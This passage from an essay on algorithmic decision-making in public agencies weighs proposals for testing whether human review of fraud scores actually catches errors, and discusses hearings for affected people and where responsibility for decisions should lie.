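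Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could use the algorithm. For the fraud score, the agency might give its caseworkers 200 old files with known outcomes and put a wrong score on 40 of them. If they overrode 30% of the wrong scores and 28% of the right ones, their review would add almost nothing, and the agency couldn't use it to justify the system.

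Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires evidence of this kind. The proposal would take agencies time and money, and caseworkers who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual. It could also delay systems that make fewer mistakes than people working alone, so an agency should be able to compare the two. But studies have found that reviewers often miss errors, which supports Green's main point. Call screeners in Allegheny County did catch some of the faulty scores, so the standard is not impossible to meet.

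Defenders of human review reply that it is meant to give people a hearing and make someone answerable for the result, as well as to catch errors. Ji argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the professional, and that it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. A woman who has lost her income may reasonably want to explain herself to someone who can restore it, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

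The reply justifies giving her a hearing, but not treating a caseworker's routine approval as a safety check. A hearing may also be the better way to find errors, because she can explain that she wrote down the wrong month, a fact the software doesn't have. The hearing works only if the official can reverse the decision and listens to her with an open mind.

It is harder to justify holding people accountable for decisions they had little control over. The caseworker who stopped the payment did not choose the software, the threshold or the workload. Margondai and colleagues propose that responsibility should pass to a person only once they have shown that they can take control, and that the developers and the organisation using the system should share it until then. Under that rule, an agency could blame the caseworker only after showing that the caseworker could have caught the error.
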